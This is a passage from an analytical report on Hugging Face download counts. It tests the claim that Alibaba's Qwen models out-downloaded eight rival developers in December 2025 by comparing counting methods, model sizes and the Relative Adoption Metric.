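Upper limit = 120 + 62.5 = 182.5

The day with 900,000 downloads is far above the limit. Deleting it would reduce the week's total from 1.52 million to 620,000, while replacing it with the middle value, 105,000, would reduce the total to 725,000. Lambert and Brand don't say how they handled abnormal days. Models without such jumps kept their original numbers.

The multiplier is more lenient than the textbook 1.5, but the test can still remove downloads that reflect real interest. A widely reported release may attract ten times the usual downloads for a day, which looks the same on a chart as a spike caused by a faulty script.

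The filter lowers the cumulative totals but not the December figures, because Lambert and Brand filtered only the older data. From August 2025 they added each month's unfiltered downloads to the filtered total. The December figures of 87.5 million and 61.3 million would therefore include any burst of automated requests that month.

### The most downloaded model on the Hub

The most downloaded single model on the Hub is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model. It is neither a Qwen model nor a language model of the kind that Lambert and Brand track. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report, lists 1.55 billion downloads for it in seven months of 2026. That is about three-quarters of Hugging Face's count for the whole Qwen family over the same period, and more than twice its count for Google and Meta combined.

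The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 averaged about 221 million downloads a month. In December 2025, Qwen and the eight rivals together had 148.8 million on Lambert and Brand's count. Even if all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was much less popular in December than in the following months, it could easily have had more downloads than all the tracked Qwen models combined. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports 255.4 million downloads for the model in a snapshot from 9 July 2026, or 9.1 per cent of the total for the 3,000 most downloaded models.

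Programs use embedding models for jobs such as finding the paragraphs in a company's files that best match a question. Once a search system works, its owner has little reason to replace the model, and the system may contact the Hub every time it starts. Thirteen of the Hub's 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none from 2026. Despite its many downloads, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had only 5,156 likes, the Hub's equivalent of a bookmark or a vote of approval.

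"Most downloaded" therefore applies to families of language models, and the claim should include that qualification. Xinhua wrote in its headline that Qwen led the "global open-source AI community", which could describe everything on the Hub. The exclusion also removes some of Alibaba's own work, including Qwen's embedding and image models.

### Uploaders and original base models

Even among language models, there is more than one reasonable way to credit a download to a family. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes two methods and accepts both as valid. The first credits the account that published the model. The second, which the paper calls "Recursive Model Attribution", traces the model back through the models it was made from and credits the developer of the original base model.

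For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by further training a 32B Qwen2.5 model on answers generated by its own much larger R1, so that the smaller model would learn to reason in a similar way. Alibaba did the expensive initial training, but many people downloaded the result because of what DeepSeek had added. Lambert and Brand classify models by the organisation that released them, so they count this one as DeepSeek's. It had 24.7 million downloads by 23 May 2026, almost as many as R1, which had 24.8 million.

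| Model | Publisher | Credit by uploader | Credit by original base |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Qwen |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Meta |
| NVLM-D-72B | Nvidia | Nvidia | Qwen |
| Copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Gensyn | Gensyn | Qwen |
| Compressed edition of Qwen3-235B | Qwen | Qwen | Qwen |

Moving the first and third of these models to Qwen would widen its December lead, since their downloads would shift from rivals' totals to Qwen's. Adding Gensyn's copy would raise Qwen's total without lowering those of the eight rivals. But the rivals' models also have copies and adaptations, so we can't tell from the models in the table whether Qwen or its rivals would gain more.

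Quantised copies are the largest group of this kind. According to The AI Wire, the Hub had 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models in August 2026, of which Qwen had published 54. Volunteers and software companies made the others, often within hours of a release. Someone who uses Qwen in a desktop program may well have one of these conversions and never download from Qwen's own repositories, in which case Lambert and Brand's December total leaves them out.

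The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) estimates how much such copies add to each developer's downloads. The site is machine-run, so its figures deserve some caution, but it describes its method. It took the Hub's 30-day counts for language models, followed each model's links back to the original base, and credited the downloads to that base's developer. In September 2026, other accounts' copies and adaptations received 38 per cent of the downloads credited to Qwen, 70 per cent of those credited to Mistral, and 8 per cent of those credited to OpenAI.

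For every 100 downloads from the developer's own account, Mistral's models had about 230 from other accounts, Qwen's had 60 and OpenAI's had 9. Counting by uploader therefore understates Mistral's downloads much more than Qwen's, and OpenAI's hardly at all.

Qwen also leads when downloads are credited to the original developer. The Stochastic Parrot puts Qwen's share of tracked language-model downloads at 51 per cent in September 2026, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. The site's other figures imply a total of roughly 317 million downloads for September 2025, with about 92 million for Qwen and 50.7 million for Meta. The other seven rivals would have needed only about 41 million between them for all eight to match Qwen, and they may well have had that many. The December claim falls between these two dates, so it is less certain under this method than under Lambert and Brand's.

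Base-model counting is only as accurate as the information about what each model was made from. Uploaders usually supply this in a tag, but some leave it out or get it wrong. The data set released with *Economies of Open Intelligence* combines download counts with such details for 851,000 models. It lists a compressed copy of Google's Gemma 3 12B, with 1.9 million downloads, as a derivative of a 1B model from the Chinese group OpenGVLab, which credits those downloads to the wrong developer and country.

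The chain can also stop too early. The Stochastic Parrot found that, outside language models, the account "nreimers" had the most credited downloads in September 2026, with 258 million against Google's 199 million. This is almost certainly because of all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The organisation Sentence Transformers publishes that model but based it on one from nreimers's account. The nreimers model was a cut-down version of a Microsoft model, so someone tracing the chain by hand would probably credit Microsoft.

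### What happens when each user counts once a day

The choice of uploader matters more when repeated downloads don't count. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, several of whose authors work at Hugging Face, uses non-public internal records and counts one download per user per day. Many of its rankings also include only downloads from a model's first year, because the paper found that old software keeps fetching models from before 2023 without meaningful use.

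The paper ranks accounts by their share of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025:

| Account | Share of downloads |
|---|---|
| LM Studio Community | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek | 9.6% |
| Comfy | 5.4% |
| Qwen | 4.6% |

LM Studio, a desktop program for running language models, has a community account that publishes converted copies of models from many developers, including Qwen. DeepSeek had twice Qwen's share. A single compressed copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, published by another group, had 0.9 per cent of all downloads, about a fifth of the total for Qwen's own account.

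This is the best public evidence that repeated downloads favour Qwen over DeepSeek, but it does not overturn the December result. The ranking covers a period that ended in August 2025, before Qwen passed Llama in Lambert and Brand's count. It includes image and video models and leaves out older models, including most of Meta's and Mistral's best-known ones. A December ranking made the same way might still have looked very different, particularly if it credited LM Studio's copies to LM Studio.

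### AI World's 750 million

The total of 700 million downloads that the Qwen team gave in January 2026 seems to contradict an article published on the website AI World on 17 December 2025. *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025) reported more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for Qwen2.5 models "ranging from 0.6 to 7B in size". If both figures were right, a few small models from one generation would have had more downloads in a year than the whole family since 2023.

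The discrepancy is larger than those two numbers suggest, because Praas and colleagues counted only downloads within a year of each model's release. Most of the small Qwen2.5 models came out in September 2024, so their count ended in September 2025. Lambert and Brand counted only 325.4 million downloads for Qwen models of every size and generation by the start of that month. Two small vision models from January 2025 remained eligible until the article appeared, but by May 2026 they had about 145 million lifetime downloads between them. Adding all of those and allowing for the first half of September still leaves about 200 million downloads unexplained.

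Praas and colleagues point out that their data include repeated downloads by the same user. Their numbers come from the public dashboard that accompanies *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which uses the Hub's ordinary counters rather than the paper's internal records. This difference in counting explains why their figure looks so large beside the paper's total of about 2 billion downloads for the whole Hub over five years (the paper gives both 1.7 and 2.2 billion), but not why it conflicts with Lambert and Brand's figure, which also includes repeats.

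The size range that Praas and colleagues give for Qwen2.5 starts at 0.6 billion parameters, but no Qwen2.5 model is that size. Nvidia's page for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives the range of the series as 0.5 to 72 billion, and 0.6B is a Qwen3 size. The 0.6B figure may be a slip or a rough estimate of the smallest model's size. If Praas and colleagues included Qwen3-0.6B by mistake, that would account for at most 108 million downloads, its lifetime total in May 2026.

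Lambert and Brand's filter is a more promising explanation. The dashboard uses raw counts, but they removed abnormal days from the data up to 10 July 2025, which covers most of the period in question. They have not published how many downloads they removed. To explain the whole difference, the filter would have had to remove hundreds of millions of Qwen downloads, possibly as many as it left.

The article by Praas and colleagues also gives a higher figure for Llama than Lambert and Brand do. It reports more than 500 million downloads in 2025 for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, again counting only the first year, while Lambert and Brand report 476 million for all Llama models by March 2026. Something specific to Qwen therefore cannot fully explain the difference between the two sources.

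Lambert and Brand's rankings by size use lifetime downloads from a snapshot of the Hub on 23 May 2026, which should include the days that the filter removed. The rankings include eight Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, which total 379 million downloads. The main models missing are Llama-3.1-8B, which can have had at most 30.2 million downloads, and Llama-3.2-3B, which can have had at most 39.4 million, because those are the totals of the tenth-placed models in their size groups. If every missing release had as many downloads as it could without reaching the top ten, the total would be about 480 million.

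These models therefore had fewer than 500 million downloads from Meta's own repositories by May 2026, eight months after the article's count for them should have ended. The filter can't explain this low total. Hugging Face might have lowered the counters in the meantime, as *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* reported for some models in June, but nobody has reported a fall before June.

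The same test is inconclusive for Qwen. The eight small Qwen2.5 models in the rankings had 621 million downloads by May 2026, and dozens of less popular ones could have taken the lifetime total past 750 million. But it is hard to see how the total could have reached 750 million by September 2025.

Copies and adaptations on other accounts are therefore the most likely source of much of the difference. The data behind the dashboard list both the uploader and the original base of each model, so Praas and colleagues could have credited every conversion and fine-tune of Qwen2.5 to Qwen. That would add Gensyn's 29 million downloads, the LM Studio conversions and DeepSeek's small R1 models built on Qwen. The same method would also raise the Llama figure. But the article names some publishers of converted models as popular creators in their own right, which suggests that at least some of its counts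 are by uploader.

Crediting copies to the original developer and applying Lambert and Brand's filter could together explain the difference, but so could an error in adding up the dashboard's data. Until someone publishes the list of models behind the 750 million figure, it is not a reliable check on the Qwen team's 700 million. Either way, the difference has little bearing on the December ranking, because most of the Qwen2.5 downloads that Praas and colleagues counted date from before October, and Lambert and Brand did not filter their December data.

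## The December figures and the choice of eight rivals

Three results follow from Lambert and Brand's totals for December 2025, 87.5 million downloads for Qwen and 61.3 million for the eight rivals together:

Ratio: 87.5 ÷ 61.3 = 1.43

Lead: 87.5 − 61.3 = 26.2 million

Qwen's share of the nine developers' downloads: 87.5 ÷ 148.8 = 59 per cent

The eight rivals averaged 7.7 million downloads in December, less than a tenth of Qwen's total, but their totals varied so widely that few were close to the average.

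### The individual rivals

Neither the paper nor Lambert's earlier post in Interconnects gives a December figure for any single rival, but the post gives some idea of the order. Lambert called DeepSeek and Meta "the second and third most downloaded creators". Meta must have been second, despite the order of the names, because he also described Llama as by far the most downloaded Western family and put OpenAI's two models about level with all of DeepSeek's, or all of Mistral's, at the end of 2025. He compared the adoption of Nvidia, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax to a rounding error.

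For four of the rivals, Lambert and Brand give totals over longer periods, from which we can calculate a monthly average. The table includes ranges because it is unclear whether their March totals stop at the end of February or run to 27 March.

| Rival | Published downloads | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 323.7 million by September 2025, 476.0 million by March 2026 | 22–25 million |
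| DeepSeek | 118.0 million since July 2025 | 13–15 million |
| OpenAI | 79.0 million since its August 2025 release | 10–12 million |
| Nvidia | 30.7 million from August 2025 to 27 March 2026 | 4 million |
| Mistral | 124.3 million in total by January 2026 | Probably 8 million at most |
| Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax | No separate totals | Unknown |

The limit for Mistral comes from the total for all European developers, which rose by 98 million in the year to March 2026. These are not December figures, and downloads were rising during the period. But the first four averages add up to between 49 and 56 million. If the total is 61.3 million, that leaves 5 to 12 million for the other four developers. This roughly fits Lambert's description, so the combined figure looks sound.

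Meta probably accounted for more than a third of the rivals' downloads, with models it had largely stopped updating. The paper's figures allow a firmer calculation for February 2026, when the eight rivals had 71.2 million downloads and the six other than Meta and DeepSeek had 32.8 million. Meta and DeepSeek together therefore had 38.4 million, more than half.

### Why "the next eight" is wrong

The news reports refer to "the next eight", and a caption in the paper similarly refers to the "next eight major organizations". The list omits Google and Microsoft, although Lambert and Brand track language models from both. Google's open model family is Gemma, and Microsoft's models include Phi and Florence-2, a small model that describes images.

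Google almost certainly had more downloads than some of the eight. Lambert and Brand's May 2026 lists of the ten most downloaded models of each size include three Google models and two Microsoft models, which together had about 104 million lifetime downloads. Nvidia and MiniMax have none. Moonshot and Zhipu have one each, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5-FP8, both released after the December count. One small Google model, gemma-3-1b-it, had 36.5 million downloads by then, compared with 30.7 million for Nvidia's whole family between August and late March.

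Lambert did not explain the omission. The most likely reason is that he did not intend the list as a ranking. He kept the six developers from his preceding chart, most of them newcomers whose progress he was following, and added Meta and DeepSeek. Google's open models had been losing ground to Qwen for a while and fell outside that focus, but any comparison with "the rest" should include them.

The omission matters more for what Lambert originally wrote than for what the newspapers repeated. In the Interconnects post he put Qwen's December downloads well above those of all the other tracked organisations combined, and then said that this "includes" the eight. If G is the December total for every tracked developer outside the nine, his statement is true only if:

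87.5 > 61.3 + G

The wider statement is true only if G, the total downloads for Google, Microsoft and the other missing developers, is below 26.2 million. The comparison with the eight named developers is correct either way, because it doesn't include G.

A true "next eight" would include Google and Microsoft instead of the two smallest rivals, whose downloads would no longer count toward the total. If those two rivals had 2 million downloads between them, Google and Microsoft would together need more than 28.2 million for the group's total to overtake Qwen's.

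### An estimate for the missing developers

Neither the post nor the paper gives a December figure for Google or Microsoft. Interconnects later opened a public Adoption Dashboard, which it updates daily, and the download numbers by organisation there can settle the question. The cumulative totals in the paper put a rough limit on G.

| Cumulative downloads by March 2026, unless stated | Millions |
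|---|---|
| All tracked models | 2,040 |
| Qwen | 942.1 |
| Meta | 476.0 |
| DeepSeek (January) | 128.2 |
| Mistral (January) | 124.3 |
| OpenAI | 79.0 |
| Nvidia | 30.7 |
| Everything else | about 260 |

The 260 million in the last row is, on balance, too high for the missing developers alone. It includes downloads for Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, which are already counted in the 61.3 million, and any downloads DeepSeek and Mistral added in January and February. The OpenAI and Nvidia totals may run a few weeks later than the others, which would lower the remainder slightly, but not enough to offset the excess.

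For G to exceed 26.2 million, the missing developers would have needed a tenth of all their downloads since November 2023 to come in one month. Qwen, which was growing much faster than most, had 9.3 per cent of its March total in December. At that rate, the missing developers would have had 24 million. At Meta's average monthly rate, about 5 per cent of its March total, they would have had about 14 million.

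Lambert's wider statement was therefore probably true for the models he tracks, but by a much smaller margin than his wording suggests. Adding 14 to 24 million to the rivals' total brings it to between 75 and 85 million, compared with Qwen's 87.5 million.

This estimate is uncertain because Lambert and Brand give the cumulative total as 2.04 billion in one place and "over 3 billion" for the tracked models in another. If the larger number were the right one to use here, the remainder would be over a billion, which is too large to be a useful limit. The larger number is most probably the raw count, while the smaller one excludes the abnormal days they filtered out. Their 70 top-ranked models alone had about 2.35 billion raw downloads by May 2026, so a raw total of 3 billion for the whole list is quite possible.

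### Hugging Face's counts for 2026

Hugging Face has published totals for Google, but for a later period. Its August report covers January to July 2026, and eWeek gives the counts for three developers. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* puts Qwen's downloads at about 55 times Moonshot's, so a fourth count can be calculated.

| Developer | January–July 2026 | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
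| Qwen | 2,045 million | 292 million |
| Google | 418 million | 60 million |
| Meta | 227 million | 32 million |
| Moonshot | about 37 million | about 5 million |

These averages may not hold for December. If Google's did, its 60 million downloads that month would be more than twice the 26.2 million needed to reverse Lambert's wider statement, so Google alone would seem to refute it.

But Hugging Face counted different models. By March 2026, American developers other than Meta had a combined total of about 247 million downloads on Lambert and Brand's count, or roughly 137 million without OpenAI and Nvidia. That smaller total covered more than two years and included Google's tracked language models as well as those of Microsoft and several others. Hugging Face then counted 418 million for Google in seven months. New releases and general growth may explain some of the difference, but they seem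 unlikely to explain all of it.

Most of the rest probably comes from models outside Lambert and Brand's list, such as embedding models and image classifiers. The Stochastic Parrot's September figure of 199 million for Google's non-language models includes other people's adaptations, so it isn't comparable with Hugging Face's either. It still shows that much of Google's popularity doesn't come from Gemma.

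The wider scope probably matters less for Meta. Its monthly average on Hugging Face's count is 32 million, fairly close to the 22 to 25 million that Lambert and Brand's data imply for the preceding autumn and winter. Taking Google's number from one source and Qwen's from the other would therefore mix two scopes, and the error would be largest for the developer whose figure is missing.

Hugging Face's own total for Qwen also depends on which repositories are included. The Next Web puts it at 2,061 million when every repository is counted. The 16 million difference is under 1 per cent and doesn't matter here, though it would be large for Moonshot.

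The 2026 counts can show whether Qwen's lead lasted. Over the seven months, Qwen had more than three times as many downloads as Google and Meta combined. For the eight rivals to match Qwen, the six not in the table (DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Zhipu and MiniMax) would have needed about 1,780 million downloads, or 254 million a month. In February, Lambert and Brand counted 71.2 million for all eight. Hugging Face's scope would raise OpenAI's count in particular, because OpenAI has published popular speech and image models, but an increase of that size is very unlikely.

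### Whether December was exceptional

One month is a small sample, and a new release or a faulty script can distort it. Lambert and Brand give the same comparison in numbers for only one other month, February 2026.

| | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 87.5 million | 153.6 million |
| The eight rivals | 61.3 million | 71.2 million |
| Qwen's lead | 26.2 million | 82.4 million |
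| Ratio | 1.43 | 2.16 |
| Qwen's share of the nine | 59% | 68% |

February was three days shorter, so daily downloads rose more than the figures in the table did, by about 94 per cent for Qwen and 29 per cent for its rivals.

Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, and Lambert and Brand warn that this may have exaggerated the lead. Their launch figures suggest that the new models contributed fairly little directly. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads in its first 30 days, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had 2.1 million in its first 14. Qwen's total was 66.1 million higher in February than in December, an increase that would have taken more than two dozen launches like the 4B model's, each with a full month to accumulate downloads.

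An older model, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, is a better candidate. This small model from October 2025 reads images as well as text. It had 206.8 million downloads by 23 May 2026, more than any other model in the paper's rankings, which averages nearly 30 million a month. The paper doesn't give monthly downloads, so we can't say how many came in December or February, but a single model of this kind could account for a good part of the change.

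Qwen's cumulative download total rose by 616.7 million between September 2025 and March 2026, which gives some idea of how December compared with the months around it. If the March total stops at the end of February, as is more likely, the increase covers six months. Subtracting December and February leaves 375.6 million for September, October, November and January, an average of 94 million a month, so December would have been slightly weak for Qwen. If the March total instead runs to 27 March, the average for those four months falls to about 57 million, and December looks unusually strong, though still far below February.

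The most recent monthly figures, for September 2026, come from The Stochastic Parrot, which takes its data from a daily archive called Model Pulse and credits downloads of copied models to the original developer. It counted 40.8 million downloads for Meta, or 4.6 per cent of the total for language models, and put Qwen's share at 51 per cent. This implies about 887 million downloads in all and roughly 450 million for Qwen, of which some 280 million came from Qwen's own account.

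That last number is close to the 292 million a month that Hugging Face counted for January to July. The source would deserve little weight without this match, which is only somewhat reassuring because both counts are based on the same counters and they don't cover exactly the same models.

Qwen had 51 per cent of downloads in September 2026, more than all other developers combined, including Google and Microsoft. Lambert's wider statement was therefore narrowly true by then, even under this method. If Qwen's share rose at a steady rate from 29 per cent a year earlier, it was about 35 per cent in December 2025, and the wider statement was false for that month by a large margin. The estimate from Lambert and Brand's totals suggests it was true, but those totals count different models and leave out other people's copies, so the claim about "every other organization" depends on what is counted.

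Meta was Qwen's largest rival in December, but its downloads on the same count had fallen by 19 per cent over the year, from 50.7 million. Total downloads for all language models rose 2.8-fold over the same period.

### When Qwen overtook Llama

Qwen overtook Llama in cumulative downloads a few months before the December comparison. Lambert and Brand date this to September 2025, when Qwen had 325.4 million downloads and Llama had 323.7 million. This is consistent with Xinhua's report that Qwen was ahead "by October 2025".

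The exact date when Qwen overtook Llama is less certain than either source suggests. Under Lambert and Brand's labelling rule, the "September" total covers downloads up to 31 August, which would put the change in August. The margin was only 1.7 million downloads, or half a per cent, and both totals depend on the filter for abnormal days, so a slightly stricter or looser filter could have moved the date by days or weeks. It could not have changed the outcome, because Qwen gained 616.7 million downloads over the following six months and Llama 152.3 million.

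A lead in monthly downloads is different from a cumulative lead, and usually comes first. Llama had the largest all-time total in the first quarter of 2025, largely because of models Meta had released the year before. Qwen could catch up only by getting more downloads than Llama each month for long enough. A family that is 60 million downloads behind its rival and gains 20 million a month leads the monthly rankings for three months before the totals are equal.

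The eight rivals combined were also still ahead of Qwen in all-time downloads at the end of December, although Qwen had 43 per cent more downloads than they did that month. Qwen had at most about 700 million cumulative downloads at New Year. DeepSeek had 128.2 million and Mistral 124.3 million, and estimates based on later totals put Meta at about 425 million and OpenAI at about 50 million. These four rivals alone add up to roughly 725 million. By March 2026 Qwen had 942.1 million and had probably just overtaken the eight in all-time downloads too.

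## Small models, large models and Qwen's lead

In December 2025, five small Qwen3 models had more downloads than all the tracked models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI and MiniMax combined. In an Interconnects post, Lambert lists the five as Qwen3-0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B, and a revised 4B model called Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

The post gives no totals, but subtracting Meta's and DeepSeek's average monthly downloads from the eight rivals' 61.3 million in December leaves roughly 21 to 26 million for the other six. The five Qwen3 models must have had more than that. Without them, Qwen would have had at most about 66 million downloads and may well have been behind the eight rivals combined.

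Lambert and Brand made a similar comparison for February 2026. Six Qwen3 models, again between 0.6B and 8B, had 32.9 million downloads, and the same six developers had 32.8 million. The Qwen figure includes quantised versions of the six models, and without them it would almost certainly have been the lower of the two. Lambert's December post does not mention quantised versions.

Lambert and Brand say Qwen's smaller models drive its lead. The six small models alone don't account for the lead in February. They made up 21 per cent of Qwen's 153.6 million downloads, and without them Qwen would still have had 120.7 million, far more than the eight rivals' 71.2 million. But most of Qwen's other popular models are small too.

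### Downloads by model size

Lambert and Brand sort their tracked models into seven size classes. Models of 7B to 9B receive 33.8 per cent of all downloads, and those of 1B to 5B receive only slightly less. All models under 10B account for about 75 per cent. Similarly, an earlier count in *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* (Lambert, 2026) found that models of 1B to 9B received more than 1.4 billion of about 2 billion downloads.

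All Hub downloads, which include specialised types such as embedding models, are even more concentrated among small models. The AI Wire reports that models under 1B parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads and those over 100B for 1 per cent. Hugging Face reported in the spring that the median size of a downloaded model rose only from 326 million parameters in 2023 to 406 million in 2025. The mean rose from 827 million to 20.8 billion over the same period because a small number of downloads were of very large models.

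Lambert and Brand's lists of the ten most downloaded models in each class show where Qwen's lead comes from. The table adds up these models' lifetime downloads to 23 May 2026, in millions.

| Size class | All ten models | Qwen's models | The eight rivals' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | 299 | 186 | 0 |
| 1–5B | 844 | 681 | 163 |
| 7–9B | 650 | 292 | 358 |
| 10–50B | 276 | 111 | 148 |
| 50–100B | 87 | 28 | 53 |
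| 100–250B | 78 | 15 | 59 |
| Over 250B | 119 | 4 | 115 |

Qwen's models have 1,317 million downloads in these lists, and the eight rivals' models have 895 million, a ratio of 1.47, close to December's 1.43. The whole lead comes from models of 5B or less, where Qwen has 867 million downloads and the rivals have 163 million, all for Llama models. From 7B upwards, the rivals lead by 732 million to 450 million.

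These figures are lifetime downloads of popular models, so they can't reproduce the December figures exactly. They include a very large total for Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, much of which may date from 2026. Without that model, Qwen still has 660 million downloads in the two smallest size classes, four times its rivals' total. The lists also overstate Qwen's dominance because they leave out less popular models, where its share is smaller. Qwen has 65 per cent of the listed downloads for models under 10B, but 44 per cent in Lambert and Brand's count of every tracked model of that size.

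Qwen therefore has more downloads than the eight combined only when small models are counted, but it leads each of them separately even without small models. Above 10B parameters, Qwen's listed models have 158 million downloads, ahead of OpenAI's 106 million, Meta's 106 million and DeepSeek's 101 million. A ranking of large models alone would probably still put Qwen first, but it would not support the claim that made the news.

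### Why small models get more downloads

Hugging Face attributes the popularity of small models to cost, speed and the hardware people have. Many laptops have enough memory for a compressed model with 8 billion parameters, but hardly anyone could run the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2 at home. The explanation is sensible, but nobody has measured how much of the difference in downloads between small and large models it accounts for, which would require asking the people and companies who downloaded them.

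Lambert gives two further reasons. The first is that developers release far more models between 1B and 9B than above 100B. He found that the typical top-ten model in the smaller range had only about four times as many downloads as the typical top-ten model above 100B. The second is automated testing, which can produce extreme totals for individual small models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had 50.5 million downloads in its first 30 days, about 90 times the average for the other leading models of its size at that age. People trying out a new model seem unlikely to have produced so many.

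Research probably contributes to Qwen's downloads as well. 凤凰网 reported that at the latest three major AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML), papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one. Small models suit researchers who need to train or run a model many times on a limited budget. But the count doesn't include which models the papers used or how often researchers downloaded them, so we can't use it to estimate what share of Qwen's downloads came from research.

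The effect of size is easier to judge when the developer and the generation are the same. Lambert and Brand write that a 1.5B model routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as a 400B one. Yet the Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 had these totals 60 days after release:

| Model | Downloads after 60 days |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.3 million |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 12.7 million |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 3.2 million |
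| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 4.2 million |

Smaller models don't always get more downloads at launch. The 35B model had twice as many as the 4B, which had only one and a half times as many as the 397B. The 35B model may owe some of its popularity to its speed, since it uses only 3 billion parameters per token. Perhaps small models gain most of their lead in downloads later, as programmers put them into tests and finished products.

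### Why Qwen leads among small models

Alibaba offers more model sizes than its rivals. Its Qwen family has at least one model in the top ten of every size class and holds 27 of the 70 places overall. None of the eight rivals appears in the class under 1B. A programmer can use Qwen models for all three of a very small model for a test, a larger one for a laptop and another for a server, and instructions written for one usually need little change for the next.

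In its August report, summarised by The AI Wire, Hugging Face credited this coverage, frequent releases and the Apache 2.0 licence for Qwen's popularity as a base for other models. Apache 2.0 is a standard licence that lets companies use, change and sell a model without paying the developer. The same reasons could explain Qwen's downloads. However, Lambert and Brand attribute Llama 3's success in 2024 to a permissive licence and a choice of sizes, and these did not keep Llama in front. In 2025, Meta largely stopped updating its small models while Alibaba released a full new range, so frequent releases look like the better explanation for why Qwen overtook Llama.

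Lambert argues in Interconnects that people adopt Chinese open models mainly because they are the most capable, with licences, sizes and documentation as secondary reasons. He compares the best open models from each country, which are generally large, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. But MiniMax M2 scored slightly higher on that index than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at the end of 2025, yet MiniMax had very few downloads while OpenAI had about as many as DeepSeek. Quality could still matter a great deal when people choose between two models of the same size. Testing this would require comparing the scores of Qwen3-0.6B or Qwen3-4B with those of their direct competitors.

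A large lead may also sustain itself. Rai describes a cycle in which developers adopt Qwen and publish adaptations that attract more users, helped by Alibaba's sales of cloud services in Southeast Asia and Africa. The cycle is plausible because anyone choosing a small model has good reason to pick one with plenty of existing tools and advice. Rai does not estimate how many downloads the cycle produces.

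Measured downloads are concentrated in small models, and Qwen leads among them. The reasons given for this are interpretations by people who know the field well. The available counts aren't enough to tell how much each contributed, because Alibaba released many sizes, improved them often and licensed most of them freely at the same time.

### Developers that release mostly large models

DeepSeek leads among models above 250B parameters, with 47 per cent of tracked downloads. Lambert and Brand describe this as the only size class where Qwen has no significant lead. Five of the ten most popular models in the class are DeepSeek's, with 71.3 million downloads between them, while Qwen's only entry has 3.8 million.

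All five together have fewer downloads than Qwen3-0.6B, which has 108 million. The family ranking counts a download of a model with 685 billion parameters the same as a download of one about a thousandth of its size, so DeepSeek's success in the largest class barely affects the ranking.

Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu are at an even greater disadvantage. According to The AI Wire, they published almost nothing below 70B in 2026. They therefore hardly compete for the three-quarters of downloads that go to models under 10B, and their low totals partly reflect what they choose to release.

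A large model can also matter a great deal to a few customers. Cursor, which makes programming software, trained its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed* notes. Most people who use large models do so through such products or online services and never download the files.

Size is only part of the explanation. OpenAI also has no open model under 10B, but its gpt-oss-20b leads the 10–50B class with 68.3 million downloads. Its gpt-oss-120b has 37.8 million in the 100–250B class, six times as many as the second-place model. A fairer test of Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu is to compare their models with others of similar size and age.

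### The Relative Adoption Metric

Lambert introduced the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) in January 2026 for this purpose. Lambert and Brand define the current version as:

RAM(m,t) = D(m,t) / C10(b,t)

Here m is the model, b is its size class and t is the number of days since its release. D(m,t) is the model's total downloads by day t, and C10(b,t) is the cutoff, the tenth-highest total among popular models of that class at the same age. Lambert and Brand choose up to 20 reference models per class and calculate scores at 7, 14, 30, 60, 90, 180 and 365 days.

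Qwen3.5-4B had about 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The cutoff for models of 1B to 5B at that age was 500,000, so the calculation is:

RAM = 2,400,000 / 500,000 = 4.8

According to Interconnects, a score above 1 means a model is on track to become one of the ten most downloaded of its size. Qwen3.5-4B, with 2.4 million downloads, was comfortably on track. The same number of downloads would have given a model over 250B parameters a score of about 11, because the 30-day cutoff for that class was only about 218,000.

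The table gives scores for some larger models. The cutoffs are downloads divided by score, so they are approximate.

| Model | Age in days | Downloads | Cutoff | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 180 | 21.5 million | 1.06 million | 20.31 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90 | 10.4 million | 1.09 million | 9.55 |
| GLM-5 | 90 | 8.1 million | 1.09 million | 7.43 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90 | 6.4 million | 1.09 million | 5.85 |
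| Kimi K2 Thinking | 90 | 1.1 million | 1.09 million | 1.01 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 90 | 372,000 | 475,000 | 0.78 |
| GLM 4.7 | 90 | 685,000 | 1.09 million | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 90 | 648,000 | 1.09 million | 0.59 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5, both from early 2026, did better than Qwen3.5-397B at the same age, which the family totals do not show. Among the older models, Kimi K2 Thinking was only just on track for the top ten, and MiniMax M2.1 and GLM 4.7 were below it. These 90-day scores date from 2026, so they cannot explain why Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax had small totals in December. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, had scored 1.77 after 30 days with only 385,000 downloads, so a model could do well for its size and still add very little to its family's total.

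### How far to trust the scores

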